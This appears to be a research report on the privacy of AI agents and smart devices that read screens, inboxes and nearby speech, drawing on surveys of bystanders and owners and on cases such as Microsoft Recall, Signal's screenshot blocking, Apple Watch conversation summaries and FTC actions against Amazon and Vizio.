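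The score of 16.6 doesn't measure acceptance of an email agent, because both offers asked respondents to trade their email for something else rather than have an agent do a task with it, such as finding a plumber's quote. The researchers added these questions after registering their study plan, so they treat the results as less rigorously tested. About 72 percent of respondents had free accounts, while people who delegate errands to an agent may be more committed users.

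AP's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (October 2026) reported that many people had quickly welcomed agents for tasks such as organizing crowded inboxes. This is a journalist's impression, but it fits the idea that people refuse access in general but grant it when they have a task for an agent.

There is little other direct evidence about agents that work inside a screen or a mailbox. Two disputes over products help, although they show what the people who spoke up objected to, not how many others agreed.

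### Microsoft Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on May 20, 2024, for a new line of computers called Copilot+ PCs. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds and stores the pictures in a database the user can search. Microsoft compared the feature to a "photographic memory".

Security researchers found that Recall's stored record was easy to access. According to *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems*, someone could reach it without administrator rights on the PC, and Recall did little or nothing to remove sensitive information. Other critics called Recall "creepy" and a "privacy nightmare".

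Microsoft first promised changes before a release planned for June 18, saying it had heard "a clear signal". It then pulled the feature and moved it to a test program. The redesign had several parts:

- Recall stays off unless the user turns it on, and users can remove it from Windows altogether, as Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft describes Recall's new security features, says the feature is opt-in* reports.
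- Windows decrypts the screenshots only when the user authenticates, according to Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs*.
- The screenshots stay on the device. Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* says that Recall does not share them with Microsoft, third parties or other Windows users on the same computer.
- Users can filter out particular apps and websites.

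Recall reached Copilot+ PCs in 2025, almost a year late and still labeled a preview, according to Thurrott's *Signal Windows App Now Protects Conversations From Screenshots by Default*. The redesign gave the owner a real choice and made the record harder to steal, but Recall still captured whatever the owner hadn't thought to filter out, including other people's messages.

Recall's security is also still disputed. In September 2026, The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* reported that a researcher who had broken the original version had also got into the new one with an ordinary Windows login. Microsoft replied that the feature was working as designed. Even if Microsoft is right, the record is only about as private as the login. Fewer than 10 percent of Windows 11 PCs could run Recall at the time.

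Microsoft has since started testing an alternative for Windows 11. Simões (2026) reports in *Windows 11 tem novo Recall e desta vez não vai espiar nada* that it resembles Recall but drops the constant monitoring. TechRadar's *'Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall'* calls the tool Context Vault and reports that some users are still hostile. Microsoft apparently also plans to release Recall more widely after making some changes, according to a German report from November, *Windows 11* (2026).

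The complaints about Recall don't show what share of Windows users objected. Microsoft's decision to hold back such a prominent feature for most of a year is better evidence that the objections were serious. Recall is now opt-in, and the number of owners who turn it on would be a better measure of acceptance than the complaints.

### Signal's protections

Signal is an encrypted messaging app run by a nonprofit. The app has to decrypt a message to display it, so software that captures the screen gets the same text the user sees.

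In May 2025, Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows 11 app by default because of Recall. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025) criticizes Microsoft for giving developers no precise way to keep an app out of Recall. Signal therefore used the setting that video services use to prevent copying, which makes screenshots of the window blank. The setting can also break screen readers and magnifiers, so users can turn it off after a warning.

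On November 20, 2026, Signal extended the approach to phones. A year earlier, *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging* (Nolan, 2025) had reported that warning from Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker. In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* (Whittaker, 2026), she objects that Apple and Google have built agents into their operating systems that capture Signal chats and make them available to a local database or a remote server. Signal can then no longer protect the data of anyone in the conversation.

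On iPhones running iOS 27, Signal now blocks all screenshots by default. On Android, it starts blocking them when it detects an AI assistant trying to read the screen. Signal chose this narrower method because, on many Android phones, the app can't detect a failed screenshot attempt and so can't explain to the user what went wrong. Signal doesn't block screenshots on Macs because it found no reliable way to do so.

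These protections and the operating systems' own settings cover different things. The table draws on Whittaker's statement, Microsoft's support page and *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits*:

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signal's "Block Siri AI" on iPhones | All screenshots of Signal | Messages an agent finds in files on the device |
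| Signal's "Screen security" on Android | All screenshots of Signal, once the app detects an assistant | Phones on which Signal can't detect the assistant |
| Apple's "Excluded Apps" | Siri reading the chosen apps | Other companies' agents |
| Gemini's screen context switches | Automatic reading in every app at once | Questions the user asks with "Ask about…" |
| Recall's filters | Screenshots of the chosen apps and websites | Anything the user forgot to list |

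None of these protections covers messages on another person's device. If one member of a group chat turns the protection off or uses a Mac, an agent on that person's device may still read everyone's messages.

Some of the controls also block too much. A user who has excluded Signal from Siri can't ask Siri about a Signal message. Signal's own block stops people from taking screenshots of a chat for themselves. Most of the controls can't distinguish an agent that reads by default from one the user has just asked for help, although the speaker and TV surveys suggest that people care a great deal about the difference.

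Agents from other companies are harder to block. Whittaker mentions Meta's agent Muse and says many such agents use accessibility settings, which exist so that people with disabilities can use their apps. If a developer blocked agents from using those settings, blind users might also be unable to use the app. According to *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to 'existential threat'* (Starks, 2026), Signal's announcement followed reports that Muse could read the text of Signal messages.

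Whittaker wants operating system companies to document what agents access and to give developers an easy way to keep an app's data away from agents. She doesn't think confidential computing, which processes data in sealed-off hardware, is a complete solution, because the provider still decides how much privacy to guarantee. Apple, Google and Microsoft didn't immediately respond when Starks asked for comment, but Whittaker says Google and Apple are talking to Signal.

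The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also supports the change. Klosowski (2026), in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, calls it "a useful new barrier". But Signal's users chose the app for its privacy, and the developer decided for them. It would be useful to know how many leave the protection on after it blocks a screenshot they want to take.

### Two tests of the speaker and TV findings

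Because there is so little direct evidence, builders may want to apply what researchers learned from speakers and TVs. They can check whether those findings carry over to software that reads screens by comparing them with the known reaction to Recall.

Several older findings would have predicted a mild reaction to Recall. It kept its data on the owner's device, and in 2018 the only recipients that people accepted without conditions were other devices in the home. It served the owner and had no advertising purpose. Its data was also a little like a TV's viewing history, which people were more willing to share than anything else the TV collected.

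That prediction would have been wrong, at least about the people who spoke up. Viewing history is a weak comparison because a list of programs made for millions of viewers is very different from a record of private letters. Poor security and the lack of a clear choice at the start also made the reaction worse. The 2018 finding that indefinite storage was among the least acceptable conditions fit that reaction better, so for a screen agent, the results on storage seem a safer guide than the results on keeping data in the home.

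In the inbox example, the user asks an agent to find the plumber's quote and say how much the job will cost. In the closest finding on smart speakers, people accepted email going to a skill that reads it aloud but rejected email going to a music skill. This suggests that they would accept the agent reading the quote, though the comparison only covers that one message.

It is much weaker for the rest of the mailbox. The speaker skill needed only the email it read out, whereas an agent may open a hundred messages to find the right one, and may be able to keep or answer them too. The score of 16.6 is a more relevant warning about that kind of access, even though it came from a question that didn't mention a task.

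A builder can make the inbox case more like the speaker case. The agent can have the mail service search for "plumber" and open only the matches, so the model never gets the message about the divorce. If the search fails, the agent can ask the user before it looks further. The access token may still allow the agent to read everything, so the limit depends on how the builder writes the software. No survey result described here shows whether users would trust such a limit, so a builder's own survey would be a good place to test it.

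### What the agent concludes from what it reads

An agent also draws conclusions from what it reads. Suppose the household agent sees a recruiter's email, a revised résumé on the screen and a day off in the calendar. It can work out that the user is looking for a new job, even though this isn't written in any of them. Excluding the mail app would hide only one of the three clues.

The survey of 598 people by Shore Ingber and Andalibi is the best evidence here on how people judge such conclusions. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report that its vignettes varied the type of information, the recipient and the "data distance", which means how far from themselves people feel an AI output is. The outputs described a person's present state, near future or distant future. The recipients included advertisers, government agencies, technology firms and medical teams.

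Respondents found passing on outputs about the present more acceptable than passing on outputs about the distant future, especially when the outputs concerned identity or major life events. They also felt that outputs about the present belonged to them more. The researchers explain that people tend to experience future events as more abstract and remote.

On this evidence, "the user is looking for a job" would be more acceptable to pass on than "the user will probably change careers within ten years", even though the first could do more damage if it reached the user's employer tomorrow. One possible reason, which the survey doesn't establish, is that people can usually tell whether a statement about their present is true, while nobody can yet check a prediction about their future.

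The symposium summary reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so a builder can't tell how much data distance matters compared with the recipient. In the vignettes, the outputs served public-interest purposes, because the researchers found it hard to assign them a clear purpose otherwise. People might be less accepting of the same outputs when a company uses them to sell something. The survey covered passing outputs on, so it doesn't show whether people mind an agent drawing a conclusion without sharing it.

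To the researchers' surprise, people who felt more resigned about digital privacy considered the flows less appropriate overall. Resigned people therefore still seem to object. Like the TV owners who saw no point in fighting the user agreement, they may keep using an agent even when they think its conclusions shouldn't be shared.

A builder who wants to test particular inferences could borrow from the questionnaire in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), which asks people how accurate an inference is and how comfortable they are with it. It also asks separately whether they would be surprised if a person who looked at their data could make the inference, and whether they are surprised that an app can. The distinction is useful because people may know that a colleague glancing at their screen could guess that they are looking for a job, without realizing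 that software could do the same.

The inference may also be wrong. If the user was only helping a friend with the résumé, an agent that stored "looking for a job" would have created a false record from three harmless facts. An agent scheduling a meeting can use the calendar entry for the day off without recording a reason for it.

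## People in view who did not choose the agent

The friend whose résumé is on the user's screen never agreed to let an agent read it, and may not know the agent exists. Most respondents in the surveys discussed so far were judging what a device might do with their own information. Klosowski (2026), in *Tech Companies Are Trying to Shift the Entire Concept of Privacy (Again)*, points out that one person's privacy choices about smart glasses, listening watches and similar products also affect strangers, colleagues, family and friends.

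### Four groups of bystanders

Bystanders differ in what they can find out about an agent and in what they can refuse:

| Group | What they can know | What they can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| People who live with the user | That the agent is there and roughly what it does | They can argue about it or mute it, but they can't easily leave |
| Visitors and workers in the home | What they notice or what the user tells them | A guest can ask the user to turn it off, but a cleaner who objects may risk the job |
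| Strangers in public | Usually nothing | They could move away or stop talking, if they knew |
| Correspondents | Nothing, unless the user mentions it | They can stop writing, but they can't take back old messages |

*Who Cares?* (Frik, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier research on bystanders inside the home. Among housemates, whoever installed a device usually has the final word on its settings. Nannies understood why parents wanted cameras but wanted at least to know about them.

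One person can belong to several groups. The sister is a visitor when she comes to lunch and a correspondent when she emails about the clinic.

### When people accept data about bystanders

Frik and colleagues surveyed 761 American adults about smart home data. Each participant imagined being either a device's owner or a bystander in one of four situations: sharing a rental with housemates, staying overnight with a friend, renting an Airbnb, or working in an employer's home. The device was always in a common area and was a camera, a speaker or a door lock without a camera. Participants were told whether the bystander had learned about the device from its owner, then rated how acceptable it would be to share the bystander's data with various recipients for various purposes. The survey produced 33,674 ratings.

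The recipient and purpose of a flow mattered most. Participants accepted many flows that kept people in the home safe or helped to investigate a crime. On average, they rejected every flow that served product recommendations. The odds of a more accepting answer were lower than for safety by 50 percent for troubleshooting the device, 68 percent for enforcing house rules, 75 percent for sharing a memory and 82 percent for monitoring work.

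The device's owner was the most acceptable recipient. The odds of acceptance were 59 percent lower for the government or the manufacturer's employees, 77 percent lower for another company's employees, and 82 percent lower for the owner's friends, family and neighbors. An agent that tells a neighbor about yesterday's visitors may therefore be harder to defend than one that sends the manufacturer a fault report.

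The situation made no detectable difference on its own, although it did in combination with other details:

- In domestic work, people in both roles accepted the use of door lock data for enforcing house rules and troubleshooting.
- People playing a friend's overnight guest also accepted these uses of lock data, but people playing the host did not.
- Sharing with the government or a company was more acceptable in an Airbnb than the general results would suggest, perhaps because the host and guest have no personal relationship.

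Frik and colleagues suggest that guests may feel obliged to accept a host's devices, and that workers tend to put their employer's interests ahead of their own privacy. If so, a high score from people playing workers partly reflects how little choice workers have. Builders shouldn't treat that score as permission to record workers.

Whether the owner had told the bystander about the device also made no detectable difference. This seems to conflict with the 2018 survey by Apthorpe and colleagues, in which notice improved most scores. But each person in that survey compared information flows with and without notice, whereas each person here read about only one level of disclosure. Even participants who imagined an uninformed bystander knew about the device themselves, because the researchers had just described it. The result is therefore only weak evidence that people don't mind secret devices.

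### What owners and bystanders want

Once Frik and colleagues had accounted for the other details, people playing owners and people playing bystanders did not differ detectably in their ratings of the flows. They did differ when the researchers asked directly about storage and sharing:

| Practice | Acceptable to people playing owners | Acceptable to people playing bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| The owner shares the bystander's data | 44% | 25% |
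| Deletion as soon as the data has served its purpose | 77% | 67% |
| Deletion after one month | 64% | 53% |
| Storage until the bystander asks for deletion | 49% | 39% |
| Indefinite storage | 10% | 5% |

People in the two roles rank the storage options in the same order, so they seem to share a norm but differ in how strictly they apply it. However, the owner chooses the settings. A builder who tests storage periods only on users will probably set a default that is somewhat too long for everyone else.

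The researchers also asked an open question about which privacy controls bystanders should have:

| Suggestion | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Tell bystanders about the device and its data practices | 21% |
| Let them opt out, for example by muting or covering it | 17% |
| Limit what the device collects or shares | 13% |
| Limit who has access | 13% |
| Limit how long the data is stored | 9% |
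| No controls for bystanders | 9% |
| Let them see their data | 7% |
| Ask for their consent | 6% |
| Have the device signal with a light or sound | 0.8% |

These percentages reflect what came to mind, so the 6 percent for consent doesn't mean that the other 94 percent opposed it. Still, people thought of being told about a device far more often than of an indicator light, which is the signal manufacturers usually provide. For speakers, 24 percent suggested a way to opt out, and 21 percent wanted limits on what the device collects because they did not want it to record private conversations. Among people playing owners, 12 percent said that bystanders need no controls, compared with 6 percent of people playing bystanders.

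### Who in the household may see what

People who live with the user are also possible recipients of what an agent perceives. He, Reitinger and colleagues, in *Contextualizing Interpersonal Data Sharing in Smart Homes* (2024), asked 1,992 American device owners how comfortable they would be sharing data from their devices with people they might deal with in person. The survey included 11 recipients and 18 kinds of data from six devices. The table gives the odds that an owner was comfortable, relative to sharing with a neighbor:

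| Group | Recipients and odds |
|---|---|
| Long-term residents | Spouse or partner 27.1, child aged 12 12.2, roommate 10.8 |
| Domestic workers | In-home caretaker 6.6, handyperson 3.6, babysitter 3.2 |
| Incidental users | Guest 2.2, police 1.6, insurance representative 1.5, landlord 1.1 |

The figures for the police, insurers and landlords were not detectably different from the figure for neighbors. He et al. propose that the length of a person's stay is a proxy for trust and for having a reason to need the data. Length of stay would be a sensible starting point for an agent's settings, though people don't always trust a roommate of three years.

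Owners' comfort with sharing depended more on the type of information than on the device. Across devices, 71 percent were uncomfortable sharing video, 67 percent audio, 59 percent information about whether anyone was home, and 28 percent energy use. Discomfort with sharing audio was about the same whether it came from a voice assistant, a camera or a TV. The exception was the record of when somebody used a device, which was more sensitive for a door lock than for a thermostat because it shows whether the door is locked. A household agent should therefore have one rule for speech, whichever microphone picked it up.

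Frik and colleagues did find that participants considered data flows from speakers less acceptable than those from cameras, even after adjustment for the kind of data. The recipients in their study included companies and the government, while He and colleagues asked only about people an owner might meet. People may also see a camera's safety purpose more easily than a speaker's.

Of the owners who were comfortable sharing data, 47 percent became uncomfortable if the recipient could get it without the owner's explicit approval. Of those comfortable sharing with a roommate, 60 percent changed their minds when the device was in a private area. Among owners who were happy to share with a spouse, 51 percent objected to the spouse sharing the data with somebody else.

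All of these people answered as the person in charge of the devices, so the results show whom owners trust, not what a recorded roommate or babysitter would accept. However, among owners who were uncomfortable sharing video, 46 percent became comfortable if the recipient appeared in it. Many owners would apparently support a feature that lets the sister see what the agent has kept about her.

### What Apple's watch keeps

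Apple's newest watches can perceive people outside the home who have no relationship with the user. Two features, Live Rewind and Siri Recap, first appeared in a test version of the watch software on November 3, 2026 (Snell, 2026, *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta*). Apple describes both on a support page. They are off until the wearer turns them on, and wearers must be at least 18, but the age limit does not protect a child who talks near an adult's watch.

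When the wearer double-presses the watch's crown, Live Rewind shows the last 15 seconds of speech as text. The text disappears about 30 seconds after the display dims, unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it. The watch also plays a chime, even in silent mode, and shows an animation to alert people nearby. Because the text covers speech from before the press, the alert comes too late for people to change what they say, though they can still ask the wearer not to save the text.

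Siri Recap summarizes conversations throughout the day. The wearer can start it manually or set times and places, such as "only at work". The watch encrypts the sound and sends it to the wearer's iPhone, which transcribes it and condenses the transcript to less than half its length. Apple's servers turn the condensed text into a short summary and send it back. Apple says the system stores no audio, that neither Apple nor anyone else can access the text on its servers, and that the summaries do not label speakers.

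Apple says its watch makes no recording that anyone could play back, although some coverage, including *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation* (Tangermann, 2026), describes it as recording every conversation nearby. The watch produces a written summary, which the wearer can keep, edit and export to other apps. Apple's page is unclear about how long an unsaved summary lasts. One heading says summaries are deleted automatically "if you take no action", but the text below it says only that they "can be set to" delete after up to seven days.

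Apple lists the chime and animation for Live Rewind only. For Siri Recap, Apple mentions notifications to the wearer and advises wearers to "consider those around you". The system is meant to leave out financial data, government identity numbers and login details, though Apple warns that the filter may miss some. Apple's examples don't include health information, so the filter might not leave out the sister's diagnosis.

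In a post to the Privacy Forum mailing list, Lauren Weinstein notes that states such as California, which require everyone in a conversation to consent, usually restrict eavesdropping as well as recording. The feature may therefore be unlawful there even if it stores no audio.

### What reviewers found

Cox (2026), in *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, describes wearing the watch over a long weekend and then to a cafe. It summarized Cox's chat with a barista, including how the barista had got a video game at a lower price. Then, as Cox sat typing in a corner, it summarized the barista's conversations with other customers about their holiday plans, a drunken night out and the city where somebody's girlfriend's family lived. Cox had not consciously heard some of these details. At home, the watch summarized Cox's partner's therapy session and parts of the partner's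 phone call in another room.

Apple says Siri Recap gives priority to conversations the wearer takes part in. Cox thinks this is untrue in practice, but what happened may still fit Apple's description. The feature is supposed to summarize the conversation most audible to the wearer, and Apple's example is a lecture in a quiet room. The software may have trouble telling a silent customer listening to a barista from a student listening to a lecturer.

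This was one journalist's test of unfinished software, so it shows what can happen but not how often it does. MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026), by contrast, concludes after two weeks of testing that the privacy safeguards limit the feature's usefulness. Tangermann cites a test by Victoria Song of The Verge, whose watch summarized TikTok videos as though they were part of Song's life.

### The stranger as subject

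The barista's conversation with the other customers makes this information flow:

- **Sender:** the barista and the customers, by talking
- **Recipient:** the wearer, by way of the watch, the phone and Apple's servers
- **Subject:** the customers, and a girlfriend's family who weren't even there
- **Information type:** holiday plans, a night out, a home city
- **Transmission principle:** no notice, and a written summary the wearer can keep

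If Apple's servers work as the company describes, Apple learns nothing, and the remaining problem is what the wearer learns. Fortuna (2026), in *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day*, respects the engineering but is skeptical about "the part of the problem that no chip design can fix".

The bystander survey offers some support for the watch, because respondents found the device's owner the most acceptable recipient of the data. But the closest purpose in the survey was sharing a memory, which people in both roles generally rejected. The main exception was that people playing owners accepted the owner receiving the data for this purpose, so wearers will probably judge the summaries more leniently than the people they overhear will. Whether bystanders would accept the storage depends on the settings. Deletion within a week falls between two options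 that most people playing bystanders accepted, but a wearer can also keep a summary indefinitely, which only 5 percent of them accepted.

The survey covered only homes, so it is an imperfect guide to a cafe. The customers know that people at the next table can hear them, which might make them more tolerant. But they have never met the wearer and can't ask for deletion. The norm in a cafe seems to be that people overhear one another and then forget what they heard, and a saved summary breaks that norm by keeping a record.

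Some public places have stricter rules. Six Colors' *Should your Apple Watch always be listening?* (2026) describes a gym with signs that ban live streaming and ask members who film their workouts to keep other people out of the picture. A wearer can schedule Siri Recap to stay off at the gym, but has to remember to do so.

Breaking a norm can still be justified if the new flow of information does enough good. Cox might want a note of what the barista told him, and he was part of that conversation. The summary of the other customers' talk contained nothing he had asked for, so there is little to weigh against their interest in being left out.

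Cox reports that some tech workers now record their lives with AI apps and that some people assume others are recording them. A defender of the watch could cite this as evidence that norms are changing, but people can expect a practice and still reject it, as many did in the smart TV survey.

### When one end of an encrypted chat has an agent

An agent can read messages from people who are nowhere near the device, even when the chat is end-to-end encrypted. The encryption stops the company that runs the app from reading messages in transit, because only the devices of the people in the chat hold the keys. But once the messages are on the screen, an agent on either device can read what both people wrote. A person who has switched off every assistant on their own phone can still have their messages read by one on the other person's phone.

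Group chats make this worse. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a one in ten chance of having an agent that reads their chats, independently of the others. In a group of ten, the chance that at least one of the other nine has such an agent is 1 - 0.9^9, or about 61 percent. An agent's summary may also last much longer than the messages themselves, which the app may delete after a day.

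Anyone who messages a friend relies on the friend's discretion, because the friend can show the message to somebody else even if it was encrypted. An agent that reads the friend's screen by default takes in every message without the friend deciding to share it, including messages the friend would have kept secret, and the friend may not realize it. Where the agent processes the messages also matters. An agent that works on the device and keeps nothing adds little to what the friend already knows, but one that sends messages to a provider gives the text to a company that the encryption was meant to exclude.

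Giving senders a veto could deny a blind recipient the assistant they need to read messages aloud. A reasonable compromise is for the agent to read a message on the device when its user asks, without storing it. Neither survey included questions about correspondents, so there is no direct measure of whether they would accept this. The nearest finding is that half of the owners who trusted a spouse with their data did not want the spouse to pass it on.

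### What the remedies cost

Each of the usual remedies helps some bystanders and costs the user something:

| Remedy | Cost to the user | Who is still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator light or sound | Some unwanted attention | People who miss it or don't know what it means, and correspondents |
| Spoken notice | Repeating it to every newcomer | Strangers who are out of earshot |
| Removing names | Notes that are harder to follow | Anyone the user can recognize from the details |
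| Discarding other voices | Half of every conversation | People whose words the user repeats |
| Consent by both sides | No capture until everyone agrees | People who can't safely refuse |

A chime suits a feature like Live Rewind, which someone activates briefly, but an all-day feature would have to chime all day. Frik and colleagues add that people often misunderstand the lights and sounds devices use as signals.

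Spoken notice is more practical at home. The researchers like the idea of a speaker that introduces itself to guests, explains what it does with data and asks for their consent. They also suggest a code on the device that guests can scan for a short privacy label, with a printed copy for people who can't scan it. They think manufacturers should provide this information, because owners often don't understand the data flows themselves.

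Removing names protects people less than it seems to. Siri Recap doesn't label speakers, but a name said aloud can still appear in the summary. Cox's partner was recognizable without a label because Cox knew who was having therapy. Removing names protects people better from an outsider who later sees the notes than from the user who was in the room. Tangermann argues that the missing labels also make the summaries much less useful.

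Discarding other people's voices would have protected the cafe's customers, but a record of only the wearer's half of a meeting would be of little use. A less strict rule would keep what other people say only while the wearer is in conversation with them. That would probably have left out both the customers and the therapy session, but the watch would need to recognize the wearer's voice. According to Song's test, Apple chose not to train Siri Recap on the wearer's voice, to preserve privacy, so the feature has trouble telling when the wearer is in a conversation. Apple's choice spares the wearer a voice profile but gives the people nearby less privacy. Many wearers would probably accept a profile that never leaves the watch, and bystanders would not need profiles.

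Consent from both sides gives the most protection. It is realistic for housemates, regular workers and planned meetings, but not in a cafe, where asking every customer would be more intrusive than the summary. Consent also means little when one side depends on the other for wages or a place to stay, so an employer who wants a nanny's agreement should be willing to turn the agent off without asking why.

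## How an accepted perception becomes a violation

Even when everyone in a room agrees to an agent, they agree to it as it was described to them. The provider may later let more people hear the recordings, keep them longer or sell what they reveal. The microphone still picks up the same sounds, but the information now goes to different recipients or is shared under different conditions.

Several of the best-known privacy cases about speakers and TVs began like this, with something users had accepted:

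| Case | What users had accepted | What happened | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review, 2019 | Software processes their requests | Employees and contractors also listen to some of them | Recipient |
| Siri's accidental activations | Siri records requests | Siri also records private talk | Information type |
| Alexa, 2023 | Amazon keeps recordings until the user deletes them | Amazon keeps transcripts after the deletion | Transmission principle |
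| Vizio, 2017 | The TV shows programs | Vizio records what people watch and sells the data | Transmission principle |
| Amazon Echo, 2025 | The speaker turns speech into text and sends only the text | The speaker sends the sound | Information type |

These are only the cases that came to light, so they can't show how often violations start this way. Some also changed more than one parameter. A company that sells data, for example, adds a recipient as well as a purpose.

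### New recipients: the people who listen

Speech recognition improves when people correct it. A reviewer plays a short clip, types what the speaker said and compares it with the software's transcript. In April 2019, Bloomberg reported that Amazon had thousands of people doing this with Alexa recordings. *Feature Creep or Just Plain Creepy?*, a study of attitudes to voice assistants, notes that the news surprised people and that the reviewers could also see sensitive details such as home addresses.

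Similar reports about Google and Apple followed in July. A contractor gave the Belgian broadcaster VRT more than a thousand Google Assistant recordings, and another told The Guardian that Siri reviewers regularly heard medical details and couples having sex. All three stories depended on people who had worked with the recordings. Owners could hardly have discovered the practice alone, because a recording looks the same in their history whether or not a stranger has played it.

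The companies reacted within weeks. Google paused its reviews in Europe. Amazon let users opt out, which protects only those who know about the reviews. Apple suspended its program, apologized, and said it would review recordings only from people who opted in and only with its own employees. Apple's remedy fits the survey evidence best, since consent was the only condition that made every recipient acceptable in 2018.

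A company can also give more people access to recordings without starting a new program. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Amazon had given 30,000 employees access to Alexa recordings for at least a year, although many of them didn't need the recordings for their work. It also alleged that employees and contractors at Ring, Amazon's home camera company, could open customers' private videos. Ring had to pay $5.8 million for refunds, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Amazon will pay $25 million in FTC child data-privacy fine*. Amazon disputed the claims about both products.

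The household agent has the same weakness. If a restaurant booking fails, an engineer may open the agent's log to find out why. The engineer would need only the booking steps to fix the fault, but a log of the whole afternoon would also show them the sister's diagnosis.

### New information: recordings nobody meant to make

A smart speaker compares incoming sound with a pattern of its wake word and starts recording if the match is close enough. Accepting looser matches catches more quiet or mumbled commands, but also more speech that only resembles the wake word. The provider then receives part of a family conversation, although the user agreed only to send requests.

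*Feature Creep or Just Plain Creepy?* drew on 11 focus groups with 65 staff members from two American universities, several of whom had had a smart speaker respond by mistake. One participant removed an Echo from the bedroom because it responded when the family talked about a son named Max. Another participant's Echo responded when a father in a film shouted "Alexis". They noticed the mistake because the speaker replied. If it had recorded silently, they would have had to find the clip in their history.

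*Feature Creep or Just Plain Creepy?* also mentions an Echo that captured a private conversation and emailed it to one of the speaker's contacts. The device collected the wrong information type, then sent it to the wrong recipient.

VRT judged that 153 of its recordings, about 15 percent, came from accidental activations. Owners in the 2019 speaker survey put the share in their own histories at more than 10 percent. The leaked clips may not be typical, but the similar figures suggest that accidental activations weren't rare.

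Reviewing even a small percentage of recordings can expose many private conversations. Google said that its reviewers heard about 0.2 percent of audio clips. If 10 million smart speakers each made one accidental recording a week and reviewers heard the same share of those, they would listen to 20,000 recordings of private conversations every week.

Shortly after The Guardian's report, Siri users sued Apple in a California federal court. They claimed that Siri had recorded them when nobody had called it, and that Apple had disclosed private conversations to others. Two plaintiffs said they saw ads for Air Jordan shoes and Olive Garden restaurants after talking about them. Apple denied wrongdoing and said it had never used Siri data to build marketing profiles.

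Apple agreed to pay $95 million in a settlement that became public in January 2025. Owners could claim up to $20 per device, for as many as five devices. Apple also agreed to confirm that it had deleted the individual Siri recordings it collected before October 2019. Because the parties settled, the case didn't establish whether any recording had led to an advertisement. The evidence that Siri recorded people by accident is much stronger, since the reviewers had heard the recordings.

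An agent that listens continuously can misjudge which speech matters, much as other agents can mishear a wake word. For example, a continuous listener might treat the sister's account of her diagnosis as a request to book a clinic appointment. The mistake may not produce an unexpected reply, so the builder has to look for it in what the agent stores.

### New conditions: data that outlasts deletion

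Amazon promised that Alexa users could delete their voice recordings at any time. According to the FTC, it deleted the files in some places but kept transcripts elsewhere, in a form it could use to develop products. Location data from the Alexa app also remained after deletion. Amazon discovered that problem in early 2018, took its first corrective action in September 2019 and did not have it fully under control until early 2022.

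More than 800,000 children had Alexa profiles, and Amazon kept their recordings forever unless a parent intervened. US law lets companies keep children's data only as long as they reasonably need it for the purpose they collected it for. Even when parents asked for deletion, Amazon kept transcripts with identifiers linking them to the child's account. The FTC points out that children speak differently from adults, which made the recordings valuable for training Alexa.

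Advocacy groups noticed the problem before the FTC acted. EPIC's *FTC Announces $25 Million Fine Against Amazon for Kids' Privacy Violations* (2023) traces the case to a complaint that groups including the Center for Digital Democracy, Fairplay and the Consumer Federation of America drafted in 2019. Parents couldn't have learned much by using the delete button, because it did remove some of the files.

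A federal court entered the agreed order, which includes a permanent injunction, in July 2023. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, Amazon has to pay the penalty, honor deletion requests and tell users how long it keeps their data. It must also delete child profiles that nobody has used for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep them. The FTC says Amazon also can't use data to create or improve products after a customer has told it to delete that data.

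In this case, the violation didn't require a change to the product. Users had accepted a flow of data that ended when they chose, but according to the government, it sometimes continued. An auditor who compared only the old and new versions of Alexa would have missed the violation.

An agent's memory makes this kind of failure more likely. If the agent writes "sister is seeing an oncologist" in its notes and the user later deletes the recording of lunch, the notes still contain the part that mattered most.

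### New conditions: viewing data for sale

A TV has to process a picture to show it. Automatic content recognition reuses that picture or the accompanying sound to record what the household watches. The TV turns short samples into digital fingerprints, which a server compares with a library of known programs.

From 2014, Vizio did this without clearly telling its customers. The FTC alleged that it captured as many as 100 billion data points a day. That would average about 9,000 for each of the 11 million TVs in the case, or one per second for two and a half hours of viewing. The tracking covered antenna broadcasts and other sources as well as Vizio's own apps.

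Vizio sold viewing histories to advertisers and other companies. It gave IP addresses to data aggregators, which matched each address to a person or household. Contracts prohibited the buyers from identifying people by name but allowed them to add details such as age, income and marital status.

Vizio described the setting that controlled all this, "Smart Interactivity", as a source of program offers and suggestions, but the FTC said it provided neither. The journalism organization ProPublica reported on the tracking in November 2015, and the FTC and New Jersey announced their settlement in February 2017.

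Vizio paid $2.2 million to settle, or about 20 cents per TV, but the other terms probably matter more. The FTC required it to disclose its practices prominently, get express consent and delete the data it collected before March 2016. An independent assessor must also check its privacy program every two years for 20 years (Winston & Strawn, *VIZIO Settles FTC and New Jersey AG Smart TV Tracking Charges*), so these checks should continue until 2037.

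The settlement applied to one manufacturer. In December 2025, Texas sued Samsung, Sony, LG, Hisense and TCL over similar practices, alleging that they recorded what people watched without consent and sold the information to target advertising, according to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung, Sony, LG, Chinese Companies Sued in Texas Privacy Cases* (2025). The cases have since gone in different directions:

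- **Samsung** settled in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Updates Privacy Notice to End Paxton TV Spying Lawsuit* (2026) reports that it agreed to collect this data only with informed consent and to add clear consent screens. A court had ordered it to stop collecting Texans' data on January 5 but withdrew the order a day later, according to CyberInsider's *Samsung to update smart TV data practices following Texas lawsuit*.
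- **LG** accepted a judgment in May 2026. It must get consent when it discloses the practice or immediately afterward, as Bloomberg Law's *LG Changes Data Collection Consent to End Texas TV Spy Suit* (2026) describes.
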